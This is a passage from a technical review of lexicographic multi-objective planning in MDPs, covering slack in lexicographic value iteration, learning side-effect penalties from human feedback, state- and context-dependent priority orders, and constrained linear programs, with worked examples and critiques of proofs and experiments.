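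The correction can use up the whole allowance. With γ = 0.9, δ = 10 and rewards that span a range of 1, the local slack is η = 1 − 10$d_B$. If there are two hidden states, sampling the probability of one of them at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on gives $d_B$ = 0.1, which leaves no slack. Sampling every 5% leaves a slack of 0.5. If rewards span a range of 30, as travel times in seconds easily could, any slack requires more than 300 evenly spaced beliefs.

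The proof also has a gap. Its error term comes from an earlier result about how well point-based planning approximates the optimal value of a single objective. Wray and Zilberstein apply that result, without a separate argument, to policies chosen to serve lower objectives from action sets that may differ from the exact ones.

They tested the algorithm on road maps of ten cities, with travel time as the first objective and the use of automated driving as the second. The largest problem, Boston, had 2,228 states and 5,570 sampled beliefs, and a graphics processor ran 500 update steps on it in about 40 minutes. They also timed an ordinary processor on eight of the cities and estimated that the graphics processor was 195 to 585 times faster. That estimate extrapolates from only ten steps on the ordinary processor, and the two programs stored their data differently. The results give both objectives'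 values only with slack, so they don't show how much slack improved the second objective.

### Side effects as the second objective

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, used slack to reduce an agent's negative side effects, which they define as undesirable results that the agent's model leaves out. For example, a robot that pushes a box to a target as quickly as possible may drag it across a rug because its model doesn't include the rug's cleanliness. The task reward is the first objective, and the second is a side-effect penalty that the agent has to learn.

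Putting harm second would be a poor choice for serious dangers. The longer conference paper, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), limits the method to effects that are undesirable but tolerable. If avoiding the rug takes ten times as long, the owner may prefer some dirt. The paper also argues that the existing task model may have been carefully tested, and that rewriting its reward whenever someone notices a side effect would mean testing it again. Keeping the penalty separate leaves the task reward untouched and limits the damage from a badly learned penalty, since the task can lose no more than the slack.

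In this method, the agent collects feedback about side effects, trains a model that predicts the penalty in situations it hasn't seen, and then plans again with both objectives.

To set the slack, the planner solves the task twice, once with every action available and once without the actions that cause side effects. The slack is the difference between the two optimal values from the starting state:

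$$\delta=\big|V_1^*(s_0)-\hat V_1^*(s_0)\big|$$

where $\hat V_1^*$ is the best value without those actions. This is the smallest total slack that allows the agent to avoid all side effects. With less, even the best clean policy would exceed the limit. If no clean policy can complete the task, the algorithm returns an infinite slack, and a person has to choose a number instead.

This total does not fit well with LVI's local rule. Suppose each step costs 1, γ is 0.95, the route across the rug takes 10 steps and the clean route takes 14. The discounted costs are 8.03 and 10.25, so the method sets δ to 2.22. LVI then sets η to (1 − γ)δ, or about 0.11. If the two routes separate at the first step, choosing the clean one there raises the discounted cost by 2.22, which is more than η allows, so the filter removes it and the robot crosses the rug. Admitting the clean route under this rule would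 require a total slack of about 44.

The papers give the (1 − γ)δ rule as background and solve the problems with a lexicographic variant of LAO\*, a heuristic search algorithm. Their agents avoided many side effects, so the solver probably applied slack less strictly than this local, worst-case rule requires. If so, the rule's guarantee would not necessarily hold for the tested policies.

The minimum slack may also sacrifice too much of the task's value. In one example, allowing the task to lose half of its optimal value removes all side effects, while allowing it to lose a quarter leaves an expected penalty of 3. A user might well prefer the smaller loss, but the algorithm returns the larger slack because it is designed to remove side effects completely.

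### Learning the penalty from feedback

The penalty can come from a person or from the agent's own exploration:

| Feedback | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The agent asks for the exact penalty of randomly chosen actions | People can rarely give exact numbers |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every action with a side effect | Mild and severe effects look the same |
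| Lenient approval | A person rejects only actions with severe effects | The agent never learns about mild ones |
| Corrections | A person watches the agent and replaces unacceptable actions | Needs constant supervision |
| Demonstrations | The agent marks its own action as harmful wherever the person acted differently | No information about states the person never visited |
| Exploration | The agent tries random actions and receives the penalty | Can be unsafe outside a simulator |

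Approval, corrections and demonstrations don't specify the size of a penalty, so the agent records a fixed penalty for any action it considers unacceptable. Corrections and demonstrations can also mislead the agent. After a correction, it treats every action except the one the person chose as unacceptable in that state, although several of the others may be fine.

The 2020 extended abstract claims success in three domains but gives results for only one, a driving task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) reports fuller experiments in two domains, box-pushing and driving. Both used 15 × 15 grids, with five test maps per domain and results averaged over 100 trials. Severe side effects carried a penalty of 10 and mild ones 5. In box-pushing, the penalty depended on the surface under the box. In driving, each step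 had a cost of 1 when moving fast and 2 when moving slowly, but driving fast through a puddle splashed water, which was severe if pedestrians were nearby and mild otherwise.

Corrections needed the fewest samples when side effects were avoidable. Random queries and strict approval brought a large reduction with 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because it missed mild effects, and demonstrations did not always bring the penalty to its minimum, even with a larger budget. All the exploration strategies worked with a reasonable number of episodes, whether the agent explored on 10%, 50% or 90% of its steps. They covered less of the map than random queries, but they mostly covered the area around the agent's usual route, where information was most useful.

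These were easy learning problems. The penalty model for box-pushing used only whether the robot was pushing the box and which of three surfaces it was on, so it had at most six combinations to learn. The driving model used speed, puddles and pedestrians, so it had at most eight. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the box-pushing model, and puddles and pedestrians from the driving model, the agents could no longer distinguish harmful situations from harmless ones and performed worse. A deployed robot may well lack such features, because its designers chose its state description for the task alone.

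They also compared the method with a weighted sum that subtracted 0.8 times a measure of side effects from the task reward. With a penalty model learned from random queries, the weighted sum did poorly at every feedback budget. With a perfect model of side effects, it did much better and sometimes came close to an agent that knew every side effect in advance. This suggests that the poor results came more from errors in the learned penalty than from the use of a weight. The comparison is rather loose, because they had to adapt the baseline from a method with different assumptions.

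On these maps, increasing the slack from 40% to 100% of the estimated minimum tended to lower the average penalty, as expected, and changed the task's cost very little. The estimated slack was usually within 15% of the task's expected cost.

Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore used 15% as the slack for box-pushing maps on which every route caused some harm. Strict approval did worse on these maps than on the others. When harm is unavoidable, the agent must choose the milder effect, but strict approval does not distinguish a penalty of 5 from one of 10. The driving task had no such maps, because slowing down always prevented a splash.

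If the whole floor is covered in rugs, planning can't help much. For such cases they proposed letting a person make small changes to the environment, such as removing a rug, after which the agent plans its task again. The agent's slack is still measured from its optimum in the original environment, so it works like a fixed threshold. If a change makes even the best policy for the task fail to meet that threshold, the agent has no acceptable policy and the person has to undo the change.

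Using slack also assumes that users will accept slower work in return for fewer side effects. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) describes an online survey about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on walls and a self-driving car that brakes sharply or drives fast through potholes. Each scenario received 183 valid responses, and people were generally willing to accept bounded losses such as a longer route, more so for the car. Because the situations were imagined, the answers don't show how much delay people would put up with every day.

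Two later papers extended the approach. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, considered several agents whose actions are harmful only in combination, so an agent trained alone cannot know about the harm. They kept the same order, with the assigned tasks first and side effects second. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the agent switches between types of feedback as it learns, picking the one it expects to be most informative about the penalty.

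## Priority orders that depend on the state

Wray and colleagues let the priority order depend on the state. They divide the state space into parts $S_1,\dots,S_\ell$, with every state in exactly one part, and give each part its own order over the same objectives. In the driving example, no single order fits both alert and tired drivers, so the states are divided by the driver's condition. Time comes before fatigue in the alert states, because an alert driver may care most about arriving soon. The order is reversed in the tired states, where the driver should above all avoid driving by hand.

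Each objective has a single slack value that applies in every part of the state space. For example, time can have a slack of 10 seconds and fatigue none. The car may then take a few seconds longer for an alert driver's comfort, but it accepts no extra fatigue once the driver is tired.

### Solving one part at a time

A trip that starts with an alert driver may end with a tired one, so the value of a turn taken now depends on what the car will do later under the other order. LVI handles this in repeated sweeps. At the start of each sweep it stores a copy of all current values, $V^{\text{fixed}}$. It then runs the single-order procedure in each part $S_j$, using that part's order. If an action leads out of the part, LVI uses the stored value of the state it leads to:

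$$V_i(s)\leftarrow\max_{a\in A_i(s)}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\bar V_i(s')\big]$$

Here $\bar V_i(s')$ is the latest value if $s'$ is in $S_j$ and the stored value otherwise. The stored values stay fixed during a sweep, so the parts can run in parallel. When every part is done, LVI stores the new values and starts the next sweep. It stops when a whole sweep barely changes the values.

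LVI must compute values for every objective in each part of the state space, including the objectives ranked last there. For example, the time an alert driver's route will take depends on how long the rest of the trip will take if the driver tires. LVI therefore computes time values for the tired states too, using only the actions that passed the fatigue filter there.

A priority order that depends on the state also changes the level from which slack is measured. Suppose the fastest possible trip takes 300 seconds, but detours after the driver tires raise the best achievable average to 330. A slack of 10 seconds then allows an average of 340 seconds rather than 310.

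### When the parts depend on each other

Within a sweep, each part converges for the same reason as a problem with one order, because the stored values are constants. Convergence across sweeps is harder, since new values in one part can change the best actions in another, which can change the first part again. Wray and colleagues get around this with an assumption they call proper partitions. For any two sets of values that LVI might hold, the difference outside the part it is solving must be no larger than the difference inside:

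$$\max_{s\notin S_j}\big|V_i^{\text{fixed}}(s)-V_i'^{\,\text{fixed}}(s)\big|\;\le\;\max_{s\in S_j}\big|V_i(s)-V'_i(s)\big|$$

This must hold until the part has converged, and that part's values must not change afterwards. Roughly, the part with the largest error converges first and stays fixed while the others converge.

This can happen when the goal state lies in part B and a robot that enters B can't leave before reaching the goal. LVI can then compute B's values without any information about part A, and use them to compute A's values. If some actions in B lead back to A, B's values still depend on A's, even with the goal in B.

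A user can check in advance whether the agent can only move forward through the parts. If so, the last part is correct after the first sweep, the one before it after the second, and so on. The driving model seems to meet this condition, because the paper describes a chance of an alert driver becoming tired but no recovery during the trip.

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, constructs a small game that shows what can go wrong when each part of the state space depends on the other. The game has two states, each controlled by a different player with its own reward. The controlling player can keep the game in that state or send it to the other one. The paper doesn't discuss lexicographic models, but the game can be read as one in which each state is a part and each player's reward is an objective. Objective 1 has priority in state 1, and objective 2 has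 priority in state 2.

| Action | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep in state 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Send from state 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep in state 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Send from state 2 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.75, keeping forever in either state is worth 4 on that state's first objective. Sending may be worth more or less than 4, depending on the other state's action. If LVI starts with all values at zero, it goes through these choices:

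| Sweep | Value of sending in state 1 | Choice in state 1 | Value of sending in state 2 | Choice in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Keep | 0 | Keep |
| 2 | 9 | Send | 0 | Keep |
| 3 | 9 | Send | 4.5 | Send |
| 4 | 5.06 | Send | 4.5 | Send |
| 5 | 5.06 | Send | 4.78 | Send |
| 6 | 2.85 | Keep | 4.78 | Send |
| 7 | 2.85 | Keep | 0 | Keep |

The values after sweep 7 are the same as after sweep 1, so LVI repeats this cycle forever.

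Solving the parts in a different order would not help, because no deterministic policy satisfies both priority orders. If the policy keeps in state 2, sending is better in state 1, and once it sends in state 1, sending is also better in state 2. Keeping then becomes better in state 1, which makes keeping better in state 2, and the cycle repeats. The only stable stationary policy sends with probability 2/3 in state 1 and 5/12 in state 2. LVI cannot return that policy because it picks one action per state.

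Such cases seem to be uncommon. Zinkevich and colleagues generated random games in which the players controlled alternate states, with two to five states and two to ten actions, and ran ordinary value iteration on them. It converged to a stationary policy in most games. Among the games where it didn't, 48% had no deterministic equilibrium, and these made up at most 5% of the games tested. The other 52% had one that value iteration didn't find. Their algorithm updates every state once per step, while LVI solves each part fully before updating the others again, so LVI's failure rate could differ. Real planning problems may also have more structure than random games.

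### An equilibrium among the parts

Wray and colleagues also prove that LVI's policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The players are the parts of the state space, and a player's move is a choice of one surviving action for every state in its part. To define the payoffs, pick any state $s_z$ and any objective *i* for each part *z*. The payoff is

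$$u_z=\min\big\{V_i^{\pi}(s_z),\;V_i(s_z)-\delta_i\big\}$$

where $V_i$ is the value LVI finds for objective *i* before lower objectives use its slack, and $V_i^\pi$ is the value the policy achieves. The equilibrium is in pure strategies, since no player randomises, and it is weak, since a player might change its move without losing anything.

The proof relies mostly on the second term in the payoff, which caps it at $V_i-\delta_i$. The slack bound keeps the policy's value at or above that cap, so every player already receives the largest payoff the game allows. Any other policy within the slack would give the same result, so the theorem adds little to the slack bound. For example, if $V_i$ is 50 and the slack is 10, payoffs are capped at 40, and policies worth 41 and 49 receive the same payoff.

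A stronger result holds without slack. Once LVI has converged, no part can improve its own first objective by changing its actions while the other parts keep theirs. This follows from value iteration, because fixing the other parts' actions leaves an ordinary MDP for that objective.

Even so, changing several parts together might improve all of them. Suppose a hotel robot alternates between day shifts, where deliveries come first, and night shifts, where cleaning comes first. It can make 1 delivery or clean 3 rooms by day, and make 3 deliveries or clean 1 room by night. The choice in one shift doesn't affect what is possible in the next, so LVI has the robot make 1 delivery by day and clean 1 room by night. If the robot swapped both choices, it would make 3 deliveries and clean 3 rooms in the same time.

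Neither shift can switch alone without losing on its own first objective, so LVI's policy is an equilibrium. But with γ = 0.9 per shift, a robot that starts by day has a discounted total of 5.3 deliveries and 4.7 rooms, when it could have had 14.2 and 15.8. The same happens, with the two objectives reversed, if it starts by night. LVI's policy is not even Pareto optimal here, which can't happen under a single strict order. (LVI converges in this example although each shift's values depend on the other's, so proper partitions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary.)

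### Why no fixed weights give the same policy

Under one strict order, a large enough weight on the top objective selects the lexicographic policy. Wray and colleagues prove that this can fail when the order changes between states. Their example has four states in two pairs, $s_1$ with $s_2$ and $s_3$ with $s_4$, and in each state the agent can stay or leave for the other state in the pair. These rewards produce the ties that the proof uses:

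| State | Reward for a step that ends there | Objective ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | (2, 0) | 1 |
| $s_2$ | (0, 1) | 2 |
| $s_3$ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| $s_4$ | (0, 2) | 2 |

The states $s_1$ and $s_3$ form one part, and $s_2$ and $s_4$ form the other. There is no slack. The policy from LVI stays put in each of the four states, because each state gives a reward for its own first objective and its partner gives no reward for that objective.

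Now replace the priorities with a weight *w* on objective 1 and 1 − *w* on objective 2. A step that ends in $s_1$ is worth 2*w* and one that ends in $s_2$ is worth 1 − *w*, so the two tie at *w* = 1/3. For the other pair the values are *w* and 2(1 − *w*), which tie at *w* = 2/3. The best actions are then:

| Weight on objective 1 | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Leave | Stay | Leave | Stay |
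| Exactly 1/3 | Tie | Tie | Leave | Stay |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Stay | Leave | Leave | Stay |
| Exactly 2/3 | Stay | Leave | Tie | Tie |
| Above 2/3 | Stay | Leave | Stay | Leave |

No weight makes the agent stay in all four states. The proof needs two pairs of states because at *w* = 1/3 a suitable tie-breaking rule makes the agent stay in both $s_1$ and $s_2$. The second pair ties at a different weight, so no single weight produces ties in both pairs.

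The proof depends on the two parts having opposite priority orders. If objective 1 came first everywhere, LVI's policy would leave $s_2$ and $s_4$, and any weight above 2/3 would give the same policy.

It also depends on considering the policy in every state at once. An agent that starts in $s_1$ never visits the other states, and any weight above 1/3 keeps it there. Adding a starting state that leads to one of the four states at random removes this dependence.

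The result covers only weighted sums of the original rewards. A new reward of 1 for staying and 0 for leaving makes LVI's policy optimal, but writing that reward requires already knowing the desired policy. A policy that no fixed weights select is also not necessarily a good one. The hotel robot's policy would need a weight on deliveries above 3/4 by day and below 1/4 by night, so no fixed weight selects it, yet equal weights would find the better plan.

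### Driving in ten cities

Wray and colleagues tested LVI on OpenStreetMap road maps of parts of ten American cities. A state records the last two intersections, whether the driver is tired and whether the car is driving itself. At each intersection the planner picks the next road and decides whether to switch on automated driving, which works only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. An alert driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 at each step, so after seven steps the driver is more likely to be tired than alert.

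The time cost is the number of seconds on the road plus 5 seconds for lights, turns and traffic. The fatigue cost is proportional to driving time when a tired driver drives manually, and close to zero otherwise. Time comes first while the driver is alert, with a slack of 10 seconds, and fatigue comes first once the driver is tired.

On a map of streets north of Boston Common, the policy sends an alert driver along a fairly direct route and a tired driver along a longer one where the car can drive itself, as intended. But the paper gives no travel times or fatigue costs for the policies, so it's unclear how much the slack contributed. The slack may have had very little effect. The paper doesn't state the discount factor either, but at γ = 0.99 the (1 − γ)δ rule would allow each action a loss of only 0.1 seconds.

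The measured results are run times, in seconds. Six of the ten cities show the pattern:

| City | States | Weighted value iteration, CPU | LVI, CPU | LVI, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99 | 433 | 30 |
| San Francisco | 2,016 | 4,236 | 4,686 | 159 |
| Los Angeles | 2,188 | 119 | 274 | 38 |
| Boston | 2,764 | 10,596 | 11,481 | 393 |
| New York | 3,608 | 14,522 | 16,219 | 526 |

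Across all ten cities, LVI on a CPU took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as value iteration on a weighted sum. The overhead was smallest on the three slowest maps, so respecting the priorities added relatively little run time where speed mattered most. The number of states was a poor predictor of run time. For example, Los Angeles has more states than San Francisco but took a small fraction of the time.

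A graphics processor (GPU) cut the time for New York from about four and a half hours to under nine minutes. Wray and colleagues report a speed-up of roughly 30 times, which holds for San Francisco, Boston and New York. The speed-up was 7 times for Los Angeles, and in Chicago the GPU was slightly slower than the CPU. They did not time the weighted sum on a GPU, which would presumably have made it faster too.

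Wray's later thesis, *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (2019), loosens the ordering in another way. It arranges the objectives in a directed acyclic graph (one-way links with no loops) instead of a single list, and each objective still has its own slack. The thesis applies this model to route planning for autonomous vehicles, again allowing some slack in travel time to increase the time the car spends driving itself.

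### Choosing the order by context

In the 2015 model, the user has to divide the state space into parts by hand. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, object that this gives no guidance when a state fits several descriptions and makes the model hard to adapt when the relevant situations change. They also want the rewards themselves to vary between situations, which the 2015 model doesn't allow.

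The model uses contexts, such as city streets, highways and construction zones. Each context has its own order over the objectives and can have its own reward functions. For example, travel time comes first on a highway, and pedestrian safety comes first in a busy city area. The model also ranks the contexts, so where they overlap, as on a city street that is also a construction zone, the higher-ranked context determines the order.

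The planner solves the problem once for each context, using LVI as if that context applied everywhere. It then combines the policies by taking, in each state, the action from the policy for that state's context. The combined policy can go in circles. For example, in a warehouse, the policy for normal areas may send the robot across slippery tiles because that is the shortest way to the goal, while the policy for slippery areas sends it straight back out. Either policy would have reached the goal if the robot had followed it all the way.

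Rustagi and colleagues call it a conflict when the combined policy has no chance of reaching the goal from some state. To find conflicts, they give the goal a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and evaluate the policy. If a state's value is zero, the policy can't reach the goal from there.

The repair starts with the lowest-ranked context involved in a conflict. The algorithm keeps the actions of all higher-ranked contexts unchanged and replans this context and any below it, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. If a conflict remains, it repeats the process starting from the next higher-ranked context. In the last round, it replans every context.

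The paper claims that this always produces a conflict-free policy when one exists, but its proof has a gap. The proof shows that replanning lower contexts leaves the higher ones' actions unchanged, but not that those actions lead to the goal. Suppose the top context ranks avoiding damage above reaching the goal, and every route to the goal risks some damage. Waiting forever is then the best policy for that context, and no change to the other contexts will make the robot move. For the claim to hold, the paper's assumption that a conflict-free policy exists under the ranking of contexts has to rule out such cases. The pseudocode returns a policy even if the final check still finds a conflict.

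Rustagi and colleagues compared several methods in three simulated domains: an underwater robot that collects samples near coral, a warehouse robot and a partly self-driving taxi. Each domain had three objectives, three contexts and five test instances, and the results are averages over 100 trials. Each cell gives the percentage of conflicts, then the percentage of trials that reached the goal:

| Method | Underwater | Warehouse | Taxi |
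|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted 2015 model | 40 / 39 | 34 / 28 | 13 / 89 |
| Neural network with weights | 29 / 62 | 11 / 94 | 4 / 99 |
| Contexts, no repair | 20 / 88 | 34 / 83 | 7 / 95 |
| Contexts with repair | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Contexts with repair, learned map | 0 / 97 | 0 / 96 | 0 / 63 |

The repair step clearly helped, but the first row is weaker evidence against the 2015 model, because Rustagi and colleagues tested their own adaptation, which plans for the contexts in descending order of rank. The original algorithm instead sweeps through all the parts repeatedly, so that each can respond to the others. The adaptation sounds much like the last round of the repair algorithm. If the two are the same, the adaptation's conflicts also suggest that the last round can fail.

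For the last row, the agent had to infer which context applied in each state. It received ten routes per instance from a simulated expert and checked which contexts' policies would have chosen the expert's actions. In states the expert never visited, the agent could distinguish the contexts only by their rewards, and it broke ties in favor of the highest-ranked context. Wrong guesses hurt most in the taxi domain, where the agent reached the goal in only 63% of trials, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The agent still had no conflicts there, because a policy counts as conflict-free if it has even a tiny chance of reaching the goal from every state.

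The paper also scales each objective by its maximum and scores each method by its worst scaled objective. The repaired planner with known contexts scored highest in every domain. This score favors balance among the objectives but doesn't show whether the planner put the right objective first in each context, which is the purpose of a lexicographic model.

Finally, they ran five trials with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, delivering an object in an indoor copy of the warehouse. The robot never reached the goal without the repair step. With the repair step and known contexts, it scored 0.90 out of 1 for avoiding slippery tiles, compared with 0.72 for the adapted 2015 model and 0.43 for the neural network. For avoiding narrow corridors where people worked, the repaired planner scored 0.93 and the adapted 2015 model scored 0.94.

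## Using slack optimally: constrained planning, 2015 to 2022

LVI can reject an action whose loss is well within the total slack. With a total slack of 10 and a local slack of 1, it rejects a single detour that lowers a robot's first objective by 5, however much the detour would improve the second objective. LVI's policy can therefore be arbitrarily worse on the second objective than the best policy within the total slack.

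Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein raised this objection in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (2015), later in the year LVI appeared, although two of them had helped design LVI. Miura and colleagues describe the paper's result as showing that LVI's solutions can be arbitrarily worse than an optimal policy. LVI's guarantee for the first objective still holds.

### Why a larger local slack doesn't help

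Suppose a delivery van passes turn-offs for a school, a clinic and a farm, in that order. Its first objective is to minimize travel time, with a total slack of 10 minutes, and its second is to maximize the number of parcels it collects. The school adds 3 minutes and 6 parcels, the clinic 4 minutes and 7 parcels, and the farm 6 minutes and 10 parcels. There is no discounting, so splitting the slack evenly gives each turn-off 3.33 minutes.

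| Method | Stops | Extra minutes | Parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVI, η = 3.33 | School | 3 | 6 |
| LVI, η = 4 | School, clinic | 7 | 13 |
| LVI, η = 6 | School, clinic, farm | 13 | 23 |
| Best deterministic policy | Clinic, farm | 10 | 17 |
| Best policy of any kind | School, clinic, and the farm on half of all trips | 10 on average | 18 |

LVI allows a stop if its delay is at most η, so raising η always adds the shortest detours first. No value of η selects the clinic and the farm without the school. Once η is large enough to allow the farm, the van makes all three stops and exceeds its slack by 3 minutes.

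### A sequence of linear programs

Pineda and colleagues replaced the local allowances with a sequence of constrained MDPs. Each one optimises the next objective while keeping every earlier objective within its slack of its own optimum. The solution to the last one is the final policy.

This method passes on only one number per objective, rather than a set of permitted actions in every state, so any slack the policy doesn't use in one state remains available in the others.

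A linear program can solve each problem in the sequence. Miura and colleagues write it for stochastic shortest path problems, which are MDPs with a starting state, a goal, costs instead of rewards, and no discounting. The unknowns are the occupation measures $x_{s,a}$, the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. They determine how often the agent enters each state and how often it acts there:

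$$\text{in}(s)=\sum_{s',a}x_{s',a}\,T(s',a,s),\qquad \text{out}(s)=\sum_a x_{s,a}$$

For objective *i*, the program is

$$\min_x\;\sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}\,C_i(s,a)$$

subject to

$$x_{s,a}\ge 0\quad\text{for every state and action}$$

$$\text{out}(s_0)-\text{in}(s_0)=1$$

$$\text{out}(s)-\text{in}(s)=0\quad\text{for every other state except the goal}$$

$$\text{in}(\text{goal})=1$$

$$\sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}\,C_j(s,a)\le V_j^*+\delta_j\quad\text{for every earlier objective } j$$

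The middle three conditions treat the agent like a unit of water. One unit enters at the start, whatever flows into a state flows out again, and one unit drains away at the goal. The last line limits the expected cost of each earlier objective over the whole run. Everything is linear because an expected cost is just each action's cost multiplied by the expected number of times the agent takes it. The policy then takes action *a* in state *s* with probability $x_{s,a}/\text{out}(s)$. (For a discounted MDP, the planner multiplies in(*s*) by γ and drops the goal condition.)

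For the van, the program reduces to choosing how often to make each stop. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the probabilities of stopping at the school, the clinic and the farm, the second stage is to maximise

$$6a+7b+10c\quad\text{subject to}\quad 3a+4b+6c\le 10,\quad 0\le a,b,c\le 1$$

The school yields 2 parcels per extra minute, the clinic 1.75 and the farm about 1.67. The best solution therefore always includes the school and the clinic, which take 7 minutes, and uses the remaining 3 minutes for half a visit to the farm, for a total of 18 parcels.

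With three or more objectives, extra slack on the first objective can make the last one worse. Suppose a short route takes no extra time, costs 4 in tolls and has 1 mile of rough road. A long route takes 2 extra minutes, has no tolls and has 9 miles of rough road. The vehicle minimizes time first, then tolls, then rough road, with no slack on tolls. With no slack on time, it takes the short route. With 2 minutes of slack on time, the lowest achievable toll falls to zero, so the vehicle has to take the long route, which increases the rough road from 1 mile to 9.

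Conversely, a planner can turn a bound on a cost into slack by subtracting the best achievable cost from the bound. A fast solver for lexicographic problems with slack would therefore solve constrained MDPs as well, as *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) points out. That paper suggests that a method like dynamic programming could handle slack when the number of steps is finite, but leaves finding one as an open problem. An ordinary backward recursion fails in the van example because whether the van should visit the farm depends on how many minutes it spends on the earlier stops.

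### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Miura and colleagues show the need for randomisation with two routes from the start to the goal. One has costs (0, 1) and the other has costs (1, 0). The first cost has a slack of 0.3. If *x* is the probability of taking the (0, 1) route and *y* the probability of taking the (1, 0) route, the second stage is

$$\min\; x\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+y=1,\quad y\le 0.3,\quad x,y\ge 0$$

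The answer is *y* = 0.3 and *x* = 0.7, so the second cost averages 0.7. A deterministic policy has to take the (0, 1) route every time, so its second cost is 1.

As the slack rises from 0 to 1, the lowest possible second cost falls steadily from 1 to 0. With deterministic policies, it stays at 1 until the slack reaches 1, then drops to 0. Under LVI, the second cost also drops from 1 to 0 when η reaches 1. A weighted sum also selects one route, except at the single weight where the two routes tie.

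Slack limits only the average, so 30% of runs in the two-route example can have a first cost of 1, which is more than three times the slack. Half of the van's trips run 13 minutes over the fastest time, and the rest run 7 minutes over.

Most states need no randomisation. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if any policy satisfies the *M* constraints of a discounted problem, some optimal stationary policy uses at most *M* more actions than a deterministic one. For a finite problem, this follows from the linear program, which has an optimal solution with no more non-zero unknowns than the flow conditions for visited states plus the cost bounds. Each visited state has one flow condition and needs at least one action, which leaves at most one extra action per cost bound. With three objectives there are two bounds, so even a policy for a million states needs to randomise in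 at most two of them. The van's problem has one bound, and its policy randomises only at the farm.

### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

Finding the best deterministic policy, one that never randomises, is much harder than finding the best policy when randomising is allowed, even though there are only finitely many deterministic policies. Feinberg showed in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem as a special case. That problem is to decide whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. It is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Miura and colleagues credit Pineda and colleagues with using Feinberg's result to show that lexicographic problems with slack are also NP-hard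 when the policy must be deterministic.

A small construction shows the connection. Take ten towns linked by one-way roads, and give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it is in its home town, including at the start. A deterministic policy either brings the agent home every *n* steps, with *n* at most 10, or never brings it back. If the agent returns every *n* steps, its discounted total is

$$1+\gamma^n+\gamma^{2n}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}$$

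With γ = 0.9, the total is about 1.535 for *n* = 10 and 1.632 for *n* = 9. If the agent never returns, the total is 1.

The first objective maximises this total, with just enough slack to permit a score of 1.535, and the second minimises it. A policy that never returns home scores too low for the slack, so the best deterministic policy takes the longest round trip from home. It scores 1.535 if some round trip visits all ten towns (a Hamiltonian cycle), and more if none does. Finding that policy therefore shows whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists. A policy that randomises can often score 1.535 by mixing short round trips with wandering elsewhere, so its score can't be used to determine whether the cycle exists.

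The van has only eight combinations of stops, so checking them all is quick, but each extra turn-off doubles the number. Allowing the van to visit the farm on half of its trips makes the problem easy to solve with a linear program.

### How the starting state changes the answer

Shakerinava and colleagues proved uniform optimality for a strict order, but total slack removes it, so the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. If the van starts at the clinic turn-off instead of before the school, the clinic and the farm together take exactly 10 minutes, so the van should always visit both. The farm's delay and number of parcels are the same, but the best probability of stopping there is 1 instead of 1/2.

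This can make the van exceed its delay limit if it replans along the way. Suppose it starts before the school and makes the school stop as planned. If it then replans at the clinic turn-off with a fresh slack of 10 minutes, it will visit both the clinic and the farm, for a total delay of 13 minutes. To stay within the original limit, a planner has to carry forward the unused slack rather than start again with the full amount.

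A limit that applies only at the start also allows very large losses in states the agent rarely reaches. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a closed bridge sends the van onto another road. A policy that wasted 1,000 minutes there would add only 10 minutes to the average and still be within the slack.

Wray's thesis therefore distinguishes between two versions of the problem. With initial slack, the limit applies only from the starting state. With universal slack, it applies from every state:

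$$V_i^*(s)-V_i^\pi(s)\le\delta_i\quad\text{for every state } s$$

Universal slack rules out the 1,000-minute loss after the bridge closes but still allows the single detour that used 5 out of a slack of 10. It would therefore answer the objection to LVI without allowing large losses in rare states. However, the linear program above can't express it, because expected costs from later states are not linear in the occupation measures. Wray formulates both versions as nonlinear programs, which are harder to solve. The thesis also offers an approximation that uses policies with a small, fixed amount of memory, but slack is then measured from the best value the approximation finds, which may not be the true optimum.

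Wray also proves that if the three rules start an objective with the same set of policies left by the earlier objectives, every policy that LVI's filter permits with η = (1 − γ)δ satisfies universal slack, and every policy that satisfies universal slack satisfies initial slack. These relations may not hold across several objectives. As the toll example showed, allowing more policies at one stage can lower the best toll and leave fewer policies for the next stage.

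### When an optimal policy reaches the goal

In a problem with a goal, a policy is proper if it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. Miura and colleagues prove that the lexicographic problem has an optimal policy that is proper under two assumptions:

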